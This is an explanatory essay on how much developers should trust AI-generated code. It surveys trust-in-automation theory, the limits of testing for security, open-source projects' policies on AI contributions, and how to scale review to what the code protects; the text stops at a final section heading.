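# How far developers should trust AI-generated code, and how that depends on what the code protects

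## What it means to trust code that cannot be fully checked

AI-generated code is source code that a language model writes from a description of what the software should do. It can reach a product in several ways. With completion, the model suggests the next few lines as a developer types, and the developer accepts them or keeps typing. With a chatbot, the developer asks for a function and pastes the reply into the program. A coding agent reads the codebase (all of a program's source code), writes code, runs it and revises it based on the result, with little step-by-step direction. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes current agents as also able to open pull requests, which are proposed changes to the codebase. Once someone approves a pull request, the team merges it into the shared code, and it reaches users in the next release. A developer who uses completion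 sees every fragment before it goes in, but when an agent writes the code, a person may first see it in the pull request.

For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. On average, they attributed about 47% of it to agents alone, 38% to themselves with some AI help, and 27% to themselves unaided. (The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains used the midpoints.) The shares vary widely among developers, and about 22% get more than four fifths of their code from agents. One in five writes nothing without AI.

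Other counts are similar. DX, a company that measures developer productivity, puts the AI-written share of code at 52.7% for the second quarter of 2026, up from 24% in the last quarter of 2025, in its *state of ai impact in engineering q2 report* (2026). These figures are developers' own estimates, and DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) interprets them as the share of work developers hand to AI rather than a literal count of lines. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Google's share rose from 25% in 2024 to 75% in April 2026. By October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was calling the number meaningless because AI now deeply influences all the code Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

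Developers may delegate less to AI when writing code that many other programs depend on, though the evidence is thin. In JetBrains' data, C and C++ developers, whose languages underlie much operating-system and cryptographic software, still write 38% of their code by hand. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the most-depended-on open-source packages. Contributors declared AI involvement in 5.32% of commits (saved changes) in July 2026, up from 0.48% in August 2025. These figures exclude undeclared use, so the true share could be much higher.

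### Trust and reliance

Engineers met the problem of depending on a machine they could not fully follow long before language models, in cockpits and control rooms, and the vocabulary comes from there. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or mechanical, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour. For code, trust is a developer's belief that the code will behave as needed, and reliance is accepting or shipping it on the strength of that belief, with whatever checking the developer has done. Lee and See draw finer lines between belief, attitude and intention, but the line between believing and acting is the one that matters here. (Their definition also contains the word "vulnerability", meaning exposure to loss. In software a vulnerability is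 something narrower, a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do what its owner forbids.)

Developers' trust in code does not fully determine whether they rely on it. Lee and See point out that workload, lack of time and a person's confidence in their own skill also shape what people do with automation. A developer who doubts a change may ship it because the release is tonight, and one who thinks it sound may still send it to a colleague because the company requires review. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts from 2025 in which researchers who program described one use of an AI tool and how they had judged the result. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher ran the code. Automated tests came up in 3% and review by another person in 2%. The researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related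 to the checks they reported, but it was related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. Most of them were scientists rather than software engineers. The 3% may also be a little low, because a remark like "I tested it" was counted as running the code.

In a 1997 paper on automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley described three ways its use goes wrong. Misuse is relying on a machine too much, so that people stop monitoring it when they need to. Disuse is neglecting a machine that would have helped, often because it gives false alarms. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Abuse occurs when managers and designers automate a job without regard for how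 it affects the people still doing it. A company that orders its staff to use agents and adds nobody to review the output would arguably be an example.

Over-reliance on code means accepting it with too little checking, given how reliable it is and how much harm a failure could do. Under-reliance means rejecting or reworking code that the evidence already supports. Rahman and colleagues draw the same distinction for pull requests, where a reviewer may approve plausible code without adequate scrutiny or reject a useful contribution despite sufficient evidence.

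Lee and See call a person's trust in automation calibrated when it matches the automation's real capability. Trust that exceeds this capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. They distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. Resolution is poor if a large change in capability barely changes the person's trust.

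A developer's trust in an AI agent can match the agent's average success rate and still be wrong for nearly every kind of task. Suppose an agent gets 99% of page-layout tasks right but only 60% of access-control tasks (deciding which user may see what), and three quarters of its work is layout. Its overall success rate is about 89%. A developer who expects 90% of all its code to be right is close to the average, but will check the layout code more than necessary and accept access rules that are wrong 40% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) found that 15 professional engineers placed similar trust in security-critical code and in boilerplate, the standard code that recurs from project to project.

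Lee and See would call that a lack of functional specificity, meaning that trust attaches to the whole system when it should attach to particular functions. They also describe temporal specificity, which is high when trust changes as circumstances change what the automation can do, for instance when an agent moves from a well-documented codebase to one full of unwritten rules, or when the vendor replaces the underlying model.

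A developer checking generated code has an advantage over a pilot supervising an autopilot, because the code is a finished text that the developer can read, run or throw away before anyone depends on it, while the autopilot keeps acting. But Lee and See also say that trust in automation rests on its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Hardly anyone can follow a language model's process, so developers rely heavily on performance, which mostly doesn't reveal security flaws. Code with a flaw in its login check can run for years without a complaint until somebody looks for the flaw.

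### Why tests cannot establish security

A test runs the code on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^22 years, so testers try only a sample.

Random sampling works well for testing ordinary reliability. If 3,000 inputs drawn at random from real use all pass, a tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than one such input in a thousand fails, because at a failure rate of one in a thousand, all 3,000 would pass only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). This inference holds only for inputs drawn in the same way, and attackers choose theirs deliberately. To be secure, code must handle every input an attacker could choose. Random testing will practically never find one bad input among 2^128, but an attacker who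 has worked out which one it is can send it on the first try. Passing tests therefore cannot establish that code is secure unless they cover every input, although a single failure is enough to show that it is not.

A web page might look up a customer by pasting the typed name into a database command. This works for thousands of names, until someone types a quotation mark followed by a command of their own and the database executes it. This flaw is called SQL injection. A tester who thinks of that input catches it at once, but testing won't reveal flaws that appear only with inputs nobody thought to try.

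Some flaws would escape a tester with unlimited time. For example, a web page might return any invoice to anyone who requests it. It returns the right invoice for every invoice number, so a test that checks only for the right invoice always passes. Neither the code nor the tests include the rule that customers may see only their own invoices. Cryptographic code has a subtler version of this problem. A routine that compares a guess with a secret and stops at the first wrong character gives the correct yes or no on every input, so a test that compares only outputs always passes. But the routine takes very slightly longer when more of the opening characters are right, and an attacker who can measure the time precisely enough can use that difference to recover the secret one character at a time.

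Agents add another difficulty because the same agent often writes both the code and its tests. If it misreads the requirement, it can make the same mistake in both, and the tests will still pass. Practitioners seem aware of this. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 of them in 31 countries, asking matched questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. For AI-authored ones, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence for approval, against 28.5% for human-authored ones, and they relied less on test coverage. These are self-reported standards, and respondents may act differently under a deadline.

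Other checks have different gaps. Scanners search source code for known insecure patterns without running it, so they can only find patterns that someone has defined. Human reviewers get tired, and they have more to read. In DX's sample, the median pull request grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026. A formal proof is a machine-checked demonstration that code has a stated property. It covers every input within its statement, but gives no assurance about anything the statement leaves out.

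Code that has passed every check nearly always carries some residual risk, the chance that a vulnerability remains. This risk depends on how often the code was flawed to begin with and on detectability, the chance that an available check will reveal a flaw if there is one. Suppose one change in ten has a vulnerability and the checks never reject sound code. If the checks catch nine flaws in ten, about one in ninety of the changes that pass is still vulnerable. If they catch only half, about one in nineteen is still vulnerable.

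### From a prototype to a cryptographic library

Whether one in ninety is tolerable depends on what the code protects. Nadia Rinsky, JetBrains' regional marketing head, expressed the common view in Gulf News' *90% of developers surveyed now use AI coding agents at work* that developers may be able to hand more of an early prototype to an agent, while software behind a critical service could need a person to review every change closely. Several kinds of code fall between these two, and they differ in who gets hurt and how far a single flaw can spread.

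| Context | Who is harmed by a flaw | How widely the code is reused |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | The developer, and anyone whose real data went into the demonstration | Hardly at all, if the team throws it away |
| Internal tool | The organisation and its staff, usually after an attacker has got hold of an account or a place on the network | Within one organisation |
| Customer-facing web application | Customers whose records it holds; anyone on the internet can probe it | One product, as a rule |
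| Login or payment code | Every account holder, because this code guards what lies behind it | One service, or many where teams share a component |
| Cryptographic library | Users of every program that includes it, most of whom have never heard of it | Potentially thousands of programs |

Security sensitivity, meaning how much harm a flaw would let an attacker do and how many people it would affect, rises fairly steadily down the table. Flaws in a library are also slow to repair, because every program that includes it stays exposed until that program's maintainers update their copy. But a project's label can understate its sensitivity. Prototypes often become products, and an internal tool that holds an administrator's password belongs nearer the bottom of the table than most internal tools.

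The difficulty of finding flaws does not rise steadily with the stakes. Developers may not check a prototype at all, but little depends on it. In a web application, scanners can detect common injection flaws by their patterns, but a missing permission rule has no pattern to match. Published standards define the correct output of a cryptographic function for a given input, so tests tend to expose wrong answers quickly, and small, exactly specified functions are well suited to formal proof. Those output tests do not reveal timing leaks, however. Code with the most at stake can therefore be easier to check, for some properties, than an ordinary web application whose owners never wrote down who may see which data.

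People can accept all of this and still disagree about what to merge. They disagree about whether code deserves extra suspicion because a model wrote it, or should meet the same standard as a colleague's. They also disagree about whether code should get more checking when its failure would do more harm, given that developers may misjudge which code is sensitive. Those who would rely on proofs and automated tests doubt that a human needs to read the code at all. Their case depends on how much of what matters anyone can state precisely enough for a machine to check. Another dispute is whether the person who prompted the agent or the one who approved the result is responsible for a flaw that gets through. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29.3% of reviewers gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause on an AI-authored pull request, twice the share who gave it for a human-authored one.

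## Keeping generated code out, or holding it to the ordinary standard

In June 2026 two groups that write critical network software settled on opposite rules for generated code. OpenSSL, whose cryptographic library many programs use to encrypt their connections, accepts such code if a person declares the AI's part in it, understands it and takes responsibility for it. NLnet Labs is a Dutch non-profit that writes software for the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. Its policy on large language models, *LLM Policy* (2026), revised on 26 June, requires a human author for all code and documentation. A serious flaw in either group's software could affect people all over the internet, so the stakes don't explain the difference. Measurements don't explain it either, because neither policy cites any.

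Both groups publish their source code and let strangers propose changes. A few maintainers decide what to merge, often without knowing who a contributor is or how they work, so the maintainers have to set written rules for contributors.

### Projects that refuse generated code

NLnet Labs' ban applies to what goes into the code, so contributors may still have an LLM analyse or review code. They may also report a vulnerability that an LLM found, as long as they verify it themselves and disclose the tool. The report may include the LLM's suggested fix, because this can help maintainers pinpoint the fault. The same fix can't be submitted as a pull request, so presumably a person writes the repair afresh.

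Some bans are older. In May 2024 the developers of the operating system NetBSD added a rule to their commit guidelines that presumes LLM-generated code to be "tainted" and forbids committing it without written approval from core, the group that leads the project (*Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website*, 2024). The guidelines still contain the rule. A month earlier, the council of the Linux distribution Gentoo had voted to forbid any contribution made with the help of AI language tools. Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) lets the council revisit the ban if someone makes the case for a tool without copyright, ethical and quality problems. CodeNote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*, a catalogue that runs to mid-2026, still lists Gentoo among the projects with outright bans.

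The ban at QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines (simulated computers inside a real one), is less settled. Berrangé, in *docs*, introduced it in June 2025, arguing that it was best to start strict and relax later. On 29 May 2026, Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, proposed letting contributors use AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Anything else, including core code that other parts depend on, would need a maintainer's agreement in advance.

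In July 2026, GCC, a collection of compilers that turns much of the world's C code into runnable programs, adopted an *AI Policy* that bans any "legally significant" contribution containing or derived from LLM output. The threshold is roughly 15 lines, according to lechynte's *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026). Maintainers may accept longer generated test cases, since a bad test is much easier to remove later than bad code, and they will review the policy by the start of 2027. Libreboot, which makes the firmware that starts a computer, relaxed its rules in November, replacing a total ban with a policy of reducing AI-generated contributions and allowing exceptions when necessary, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026).

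Only a minority of formal policies ban AI-generated code outright. CodeNote cites an early 2026 count of more than 63 policies, of which roughly 14 were hard bans and about a third required disclosure.

### What generated patches cost reviewers

Reviewers usually assume that whoever wrote a patch (a proposed change) chose each line for a reason, and they can ask what it was. If a model wrote the patch and the person who sent it only skimmed the result, nobody can vouch for the reasoning, and the reviewer has to reconstruct it from the code. Even while proposing to loosen QEMU's ban, Bonzini concedes that AI makes a patch less work to produce but, if anything, more work to review. A model can generate an explanation of its code, but the reviewer then has to check the explanation too.

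Human contributors also paste in code they don't understand, and reviewers never see anyone's reasoning directly. But a tidy patch used to be a fair sign of a careful author, because patches took hours or days to write and the effort put off most people with no real interest in the project. Tidiness is no longer a fair sign of care, because anyone can produce a plausible patch in seconds.

Generated patches can hurt a project even if many of them are good. Suppose a maintainer has time to review ten patches a week and receives ten, of which eight deserve merging. Then thirty generated patches start arriving each week as well, of which six deserve merging. The maintainer now receives fourteen good patches a week instead of eight, but they make up only 35% of the total. If the maintainer picks ten to review at random, three or four will typically be good. A ban that everyone obeyed would bring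 that number back to eight.

These numbers are invented, and the argument assumes that generated patches are worse on average and that maintainers cannot spot the bad ones quickly. If the generated patches were as good as the others, the maintainer would merge about eight a week with or without a ban.

Maintainers report receiving many more poor patches. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, put the rise in bad pull requests at roughly tenfold or more, according to CodeNote. Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) describes the same problem at Godot, a game engine with less at stake in security: pull requests take less effort to make, but the work of reviewing them and the number of available reviewers haven't changed. The foundation also says that volunteers put up with the tedium of reviewing partly because their comments teach newcomers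 who may become maintainers. A contributor who just feeds those comments to a model learns nothing from them. Godot now bans substantial AI-generated code, as Hackaday's *Godot's New Contributing Policy Adds Barriers For AI Slop* (2026) reports. These maintainers are describing their own queues and haven't compared generated and human patches for the same task, so their accounts support the claim about workload better than any claim about how secure the code is.

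### One standard, and a person who answers for the code

The experience of curl, a data-transfer program with tens of billions of installations, suggests that the quality of AI-assisted work depends a lot on who is using the AI. Until January 2026, curl paid rewards for vulnerability reports. According to CodeNote, about one report in six was valid in 2024, but fewer than one in twenty was by the end of 2025, as people sent in flaws that AI tools had made up. Yet in 2025 a researcher using an AI-based analyser found more than 100 real bugs in curl that older tools had missed. These were bug reports rather than patches, but banning generated patches because most are bad would similarly exclude the good ones.

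OpenSSL's policy holds generated code to the same quality, legal and security standards as all other code, and makes the contributor responsible for checking it. The policy warns that AI tools can produce insecure code that looks plausible. Contributors must not submit output they haven't "read, understood and tested", and generated code needs appropriate tests, like any other contribution. If AI produced a non-trivial part of a submission, the contributor names the tool and model in an Assisted-by line in the commit message. The contributor must also have signed a new version of the project's licence agreement, which includes a declaration that they have reviewed and understood the output.

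The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has similar rules. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces them to a meeting of maintainers in late 2025. Contributors certify each patch with a Signed-off-by line, and the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* allows only a human to add one. That person must review all the generated code and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant that finds a bug must, with rare exceptions, also write a fix, build it and check that it works, but it must never send anything itself. Kernel maintainers therefore want a generated fix, whereas NLnet Labs accepts one only as a clue.

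Other projects have copied these rules or written similar ones. In June 2026, Zuschlag (2026) added the kernel's Assisted-by line to the *docs/process* documentation of Xen, which runs virtual machines. The compiler project LLVM requires a "human in the loop" who has read all generated code before asking anyone else to review it and can answer questions about it, according to Phoronix's *LLVM Adopts "Human In The Loop" Policy For AI/Tool-Assisted Contributions*. CodeNote groups the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organization that also publishes software, with these projects.

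The argument for holding all code to the same standard is that an attacker can exploit a flaw just as easily whether a person or a model wrote it. A project that judges only the code can accept a good fix from any source without working out where it came from. But this approach depends on reviewers being able to judge the code well enough, and the argument for excluding generated code is based on the premise that they can't keep up.

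A strict single standard also makes disclosure look pointless. Developers of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, drew that conclusion and dropped their requirement to label AI-assisted changes. In the debate that lechynte summarises, one of them said, "There are only good PRs or bad PRs." The best defence of labels is that they can help reviewers decide what to check while holding all code to the same standard. Kernel developer Brauner argued in *coding-assistants* that the label "LLM" alone is enough to tell reviewers to take special care. Corbet and Brauner (2026) wrote in July, also in *coding-assistants*, that naming the model adds little useful information and gives its maker free advertising. The kernel's rules now call only for "LLM", while OpenSSL's still call for the model's name and version.

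Bonzini's proposal for QEMU would make the label more useful by recording whether AI was used for code, tests, documentation or research. A reviewer who sees that AI wrote both the code and the tests would know to give a passing test less weight.

### Copyright reasons and security reasons

Much of this rule-making concerns copyright and has little to do with whether generated code is safe. NetBSD's rule is part of a guideline about licences, and its developers use "tainted" to mean code that may include someone else's copyrighted work. The original ban in QEMU's *code provenance* rests on the Developer Certificate of Origin, in which contributors certify, by adding a Signed-off-by line, that they have the legal right to submit the code. QEMU's developers reasoned that nobody could honestly certify this for a model's output, because the copyright status of that output is unsettled. Kernel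 developers use the same certificate but concluded only that a human has to sign it.

GCC's reason is also legal. Its licence, the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code. The project enforces that requirement through copyright, which code without a human author may not have.

OpenSSL's maintainers had a similar problem and solved it by rewriting their contributor agreement, which had assumed that the contributor was the author and could license the copyright. According to OpenSSL's announcement, nobody can own entirely AI-generated work in most jurisdictions. Under a new clause, the contributor acknowledges not owning such material, and the project accepts it on that basis. The announcement also says that the change was made now because AI tools had improved dramatically and more pull requests seemed to come from them. It credits AI models with discovering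 many of the vulnerabilities recently fixed in the library, but gives no evidence about whether they can write code without such flaws, which is a different task.

Peter Maydell, another QEMU maintainer, pointed out in reply to Bonzini that concerns about copyright and workload lead to different rules. If the limit exists to spare reviewers, a maintainer willing to read a patch can reasonably waive it. But if it exists so that the project never has to remove infringing code that other code depends on, one maintainer shouldn't be able to waive it, because the whole project bears the risk. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might recognise code so specific to QEMU that the model could hardly have copied it.

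Resolving the copyright question would not make generated code more secure, so the bans at NetBSD, QEMU and GCC are weak evidence that experts consider it unsafe. OpenSSL's acceptance is equally weak evidence that they consider it safe. Gentoo's policy raises copyright and ethical objections, but it also cites quality concerns, namely the risk of plausible but meaningless output and the "unfair human effort" of finding the mistakes. NLnet Labs' policy requires human authors but cites neither copyright nor security as a reason. The closest it comes to a reason is that its staff want to deal with humans and want contributors to respect their time.

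### Whether a ban can be enforced

Maintainers cannot reliably prove that a model wrote a patch, and they disagree about how often they can tell. In the debate over GCC's rule, the maintainer of the Linux manual pages said he could easily recognise AI in substantial patches from newcomers, because they got something right and then made a basic mistake two lines away. When he confronted the contributors, they admitted it, and some rewrote the patch by hand while others left. A systemd developer replied that when a competent programmer uses a recent model, the result is indistinguishable from human work. Both may be right, since, as lechynte observes, people who believe they can always tell notice only the bad cases.

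If so, a ban mostly affects honest people. Careless submitters don't read policies, and maintainers would reject their patches anyway. Skilled programmers who are willing to lie will get theirs through. The people who leave or write the code by hand are those conscientious enough to follow the rule, and they would probably have checked the AI's work most carefully. Someone trying to plant a backdoor wouldn't obey a ban or fill in a disclosure line. But one commenter in the same debate argued that rule-breakers eventually slip up because they have to keep answering questions about code they didn't write. Such questioning works best against regular contributors, who have a reputation to lose.

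Disclosure rules also depend on honesty, but they give contributors less reason to lie. Admitting to AI use under a ban means rejection, while under OpenSSL's rules it means adding a line to the commit message and perhaps getting a closer review. Even so, compliance seems inconsistent. Contributors to widely used open-source packages declare AI involvement in a far smaller share of their work than JetBrains' respondents attribute to agents. The two groups differ, so the gap doesn't measure concealment, but it is wide enough to suggest that some occurs. According to a note accompanying Corbet and Brauner's patch, at least one kernel maintainer removes the Assisted-by lines before applying patches.

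Honest labels could also give an overloaded maintainer much of the benefit expected from a ban. In the example above, the maintainer could read the ten unlabelled patches first, still merge eight, and then read the labelled ones if time allowed. If nobody ever got to a contributor's labelled patches, the effect on that contributor would be the same as a ban.

### What a declaration of understanding proves

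The hardest question for the single standard came up when the developers of Bitcoin Core, the Bitcoin network's main software, debated how to handle AI contributions. On 26 May 2026 willcl-ark (2026), in *doc*, proposed a policy that welcomed AI as a tool, banned autonomous agents from contributing and expected contributors to explain their changes in their own words. Another developer, mzumsande, thought this was too weak. He argued that many well-meaning Bitcoin enthusiasts who can't program in C++ would study a model's output until they believed they understood it, summarise it in their own words and open a pull request. They would meet the rule as written but still take up scarce review time without adding much.

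He wanted contributors to know the language, understand the surrounding code and be able to have written the change themselves. willcl-ark at first thought these conditions weren't worthwhile, but then accepted the argument and added them. Others doubted that any document would help. One objected that it wouldn't stop spam, and another pointed out that a contributor should understand a change whether or not AI wrote it. The proposal was still open on 22 June.

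"Could have written it" is a stricter condition than OpenSSL's "reviewed and understood", but it concerns the contributor's skill, and a skilled programmer may not have checked this particular patch. Neither condition guarantees that the contributor knows what an attacker would look for. A contributor might be able to explain every line of a routine that checks a guess against a secret, and to write it unaided, without knowing that its timing leaks the secret.

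Declarations also tend to reflect confidence, which was a poor guide to checking among the researchers O'Brien and colleagues studied. OpenSSL's contributors promise without qualification that they have reviewed and understood their code, but only "to the best of Your knowledge" that it infringes nobody's rights. The promise of review is stronger on paper, but the project has no direct way to see whether a contributor has kept it.

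Some rules call for evidence that a maintainer can check by rerunning it. Under the kernel's rules, an AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug must try to build a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug on demand. QEMU's proposed rules require contributors to confirm that a generated regression test fails without the fix and passes for the right reason with it. Reviewers can also ask questions to find out whether a contributor understands the code, but this only works if the contributor answers unaided, so willcl-ark's draft forbids copying replies from an AI. These checks may still miss a flaw that neither the contributor nor the reviewer has thought of.

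A declaration at least attaches a name to the code, which helps if that person is still around when something breaks. In the GCC debate, a developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, asked who would answer bug reports on today's AI-generated patches in three years' time, given how many come from throwaway accounts. The owner of such an account risks almost nothing by making a false declaration. willcl-ark's first draft said that contributors were expected to be responsible for any code they published, but willcl-ark deleted the sentence after a reviewer asked what "responsible" meant.

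Since February 2026, according to CodeNote, Ghostty's maintainers have required newcomers to introduce themselves in their own words and find someone to vouch for them before they can open a pull request. Bitcoin Core's developers discussed a similar scheme, but willcl-ark thought the project didn't need it yet. Vouching makes it harder to contribute from a throwaway account, and it works the same way whether or not the newcomer uses AI. But it also turns away some capable strangers, and maintainers still have to review what accepted newcomers submit.

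## Matching the amount of checking to the cost of failure

GCC's maintainers make an exception for generated test cases, in effect judging code by how much harm a mistake could do. Some developers would apply that principle to all generated code, checking it closely where a flaw could do serious harm and barely at all where it couldn't. *Agentic Code Review* argues that no single amount of review can suit both someone building a side project for a dozen users and a team maintaining a ten-year-old business system, because they face almost none of the same constraints.

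### Böckeler's three questions

In *I still care about the code* (2025), Birgitta Böckeler, who leads AI-assisted software delivery at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes programming with generative AI as constant risk assessment. She first asks how likely something is to go wrong, which depends on the tool, the difficulty of the problem and whether the AI has the context it needs. She then asks how bad a failure would be, including whether someone would call her in the middle of the night and whether the business depends on the code. Finally, she asks how likely she is to notice a problem, given the kind of review the code will get and her confidence in the rest of the safety net.

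She suggests that anyone tempted to stop reading code imagine being on call for the application and ask when it would be acceptable to deploy a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines. She points out that most teams are nervous even about automatically merging routine dependency updates. At a minimum, she wants to keep up with the test code.

Böckeler argues against the idea that programmers will rarely read source code, just as they now rarely read assembly language, the low-level instructions that compilers produce. A compiler turns the same structured input into the same output every time, whereas a language model infers what the user probably wanted. She thinks no amount of context, tooling or model power makes the chance of a mistake negligible, so she still cares about the code, especially when a mistake would have a high impact and be hard to detect.

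*When Should You Trust AI-Generated Code?*, by Programmer DD, summarises a longer article, *To vibe or not to vibe*, that turns the three answers into a sliding scale. A developer can accept whatever works when errors are unlikely, harmless and easy to notice, but should review intensively and have a fallback ready when errors are likely, serious and hard to notice.

The article's example falls in the middle. A team used AI to write specifications of an old system that thousands of outside partners relied on. The model often had trouble following its instructions, so the team ran the prompts several times. The team also couldn't see all the source code, so it analysed the compiled program as well. No existing tests could confirm the result, so the team planned to bring in people who knew the business and to write its own tests. The three questions helped the team choose which checks to add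 and how many.

### What the levels in older standards add

Engineers matched the amount of checking to the stakes long before AI wrote code. OWASP, a software security non-profit, maintains the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a list of security requirements that developers can use to judge how much trust a web application deserves. According to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, version 5.0 puts about 20% of its requirements at Level 1, the minimum for any web application. Level 2 adds about 50%, for most business applications that handle sensitive data. Level 3 adds the remaining 30%, for settings such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

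Yardeni's *What's New in ASVS v5* (2026) explains that a Level 1 application must reject login tokens that have expired or are marked as needing no signature. Level 2 adds protection against a program using memory it has already released. It also requires the application to log failures of its security controls, according to SoftwareMill's *What's New in ASVS 5.0*. Level 3 adds defences against text searches that an attacker can make run almost endlessly, and a plan for replacing today's cryptography before quantum computers threaten it.

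The previous version, 4.0.3, covered both flaws that ordinary tests missed in the invoice and secret-guessing examples. Cornucopia's *Operation Level Access Control* shows that protection against users reading or changing other people's records applied from Level 1. According to Cornucopia, the rule that cryptographic operations must take the same time whatever the secret applied only at Level 3. That makes sense for web applications, where an attacker can read someone else's invoice just by changing a number but needs careful measurement to exploit a timing leak. A cryptographic library would need the timing rule from the start.

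A higher ASVS level therefore mostly adds kinds of flaw to rule out, rather than requiring a closer look at the same ones. Even the lowest level requires more than a token check. SoftwareMill notes that version 5.0 treats testing without access to internal material, such as the code, as insufficient on its own. OWASP's *ASVS process* adds that the levels are not a judgement of merit, and that Level 1 is a valid choice for an application that needs no more. Other schemes vary how rigorous the checking is. Under the App Defense Alliance's cloud assessment, which is based on ASVS, the owner of a low-risk application can assess it personally or run an automated scan, according to the security firm NCC Group.

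Aviation authorities use a standard called DO-178C to approve the software in commercial aircraft. It assigns each piece of software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have, and each level has a set of objectives that developers must show they have met. For some objectives, someone other than the author must verify the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent verifier |
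|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries, or a crew much less able to fly | 69 | 18 |
| C | A much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Inconvenience, or a slightly heavier workload | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The number of objectives more than doubles from level D to level C. From level C to level A, it rises by only nine, but the number of objectives that need an independent verifier rises by 25.

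Only level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, a demanding form of testing in which testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a rule might allow access if an account is active and the user is either its owner or an administrator. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each condition matters. Like the tests in the invoice example, these tests would not reveal a missing condition, such as a second login step, if the written requirements also left it out.

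DO-178C levels depend only on the consequences of failure, not on how likely a particular programmer or tool is to make a mistake. To decide how closely to check a generated change, a developer also needs to answer Böckeler's other two questions and consider how much work the check would take.

### When a check is worth its price

Let q be the chance that a change contains a vulnerability, and L the average loss if the vulnerability ships, allowing for the chance that no attacker ever finds it. With no check, the expected loss is q × L. Now add a check that costs c and finds the vulnerability with probability d, which is its detectability. If the developer fixes whatever the check finds, the expected loss falls to q × (1 − d) × L, a saving of q × d × L. The check pays for itself when

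c < q × d × L.

If several checks are independent, the chance that a vulnerability gets past all of them is q × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …, with one (1 − d) factor for each check. The formulas assume that checks raise no false alarms and that repairs cost nothing, but a team can allow for both by adding their cost to c.

Suppose one change in five contains a vulnerability (q = 0.2), and a $300 review finds half of them (d = 0.5). These figures and the dollar amounts below are illustrative. For a prototype where a flaw would cost $1,000, the review saves 0.2 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $100 on average, so it isn't worth $300. For a web application where a flaw would cost $50,000, it saves $5,000 on average and is clearly worth doing. The review breaks even when a flaw would cost $3,000.

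Of every hundred changes, the review stops ten and passes ninety. Ten of those ninety are still vulnerable, so the residual risk is about 11%.

Suppose a flaw in a cryptographic library would cost $10 million. After the review, the chance that a change still has a vulnerability is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, taken across all changes, including those the developers have repaired. A specialist audit costs another $20,000 and finds 60% of the remaining flaws, which reduces the expected loss by 0.1 × 0.6 × $10 million = $600,000.

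| Code | Loss if a flaw ships | Saved by the $300 review | Saved by a further $20,000 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | $1,000 | $100 | $60 |
| Web application | $50,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Cryptographic library | $10 million | $1 million | $600,000 |

With these figures, the prototype gets neither check, the web application gets the review, and the library gets both. The prototype could still get a cheaper check. An automated scan that costs $5 and finds only a fifth of vulnerabilities would be worth running on any code where a flaw could cost more than $125.

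Better models lower q, which matters most for code near a threshold. If only one change in fifty were vulnerable, the review would break even at a potential loss of $30,000 instead of $3,000, so many small applications could skip it. The library would still need both checks, since the audit alone would save $60,000.

In the same calculation, 4% of changes to the library still contain a vulnerability after both checks, for an expected loss of $400,000 per change. The web application's expected loss would be $10,000 with no checks. Grading directs effort to where it saves the most, but the code with the most at stake can still have the highest expected loss.

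Checking generated code can be well worth the price even when the code isn't worth shipping. Suppose a specialist writing by hand would introduce a vulnerability in one change in ten, compared with the AI's one in five. After the same two checks, 2% of changes would still have a vulnerability, and the expected loss would fall by $200,000, which is probably more than the specialist would charge. So if specialists do make fewer mistakes than the AI, someone who accepts this arithmetic could still want to keep generated code out of a library.

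### Checks that miss the same flaws

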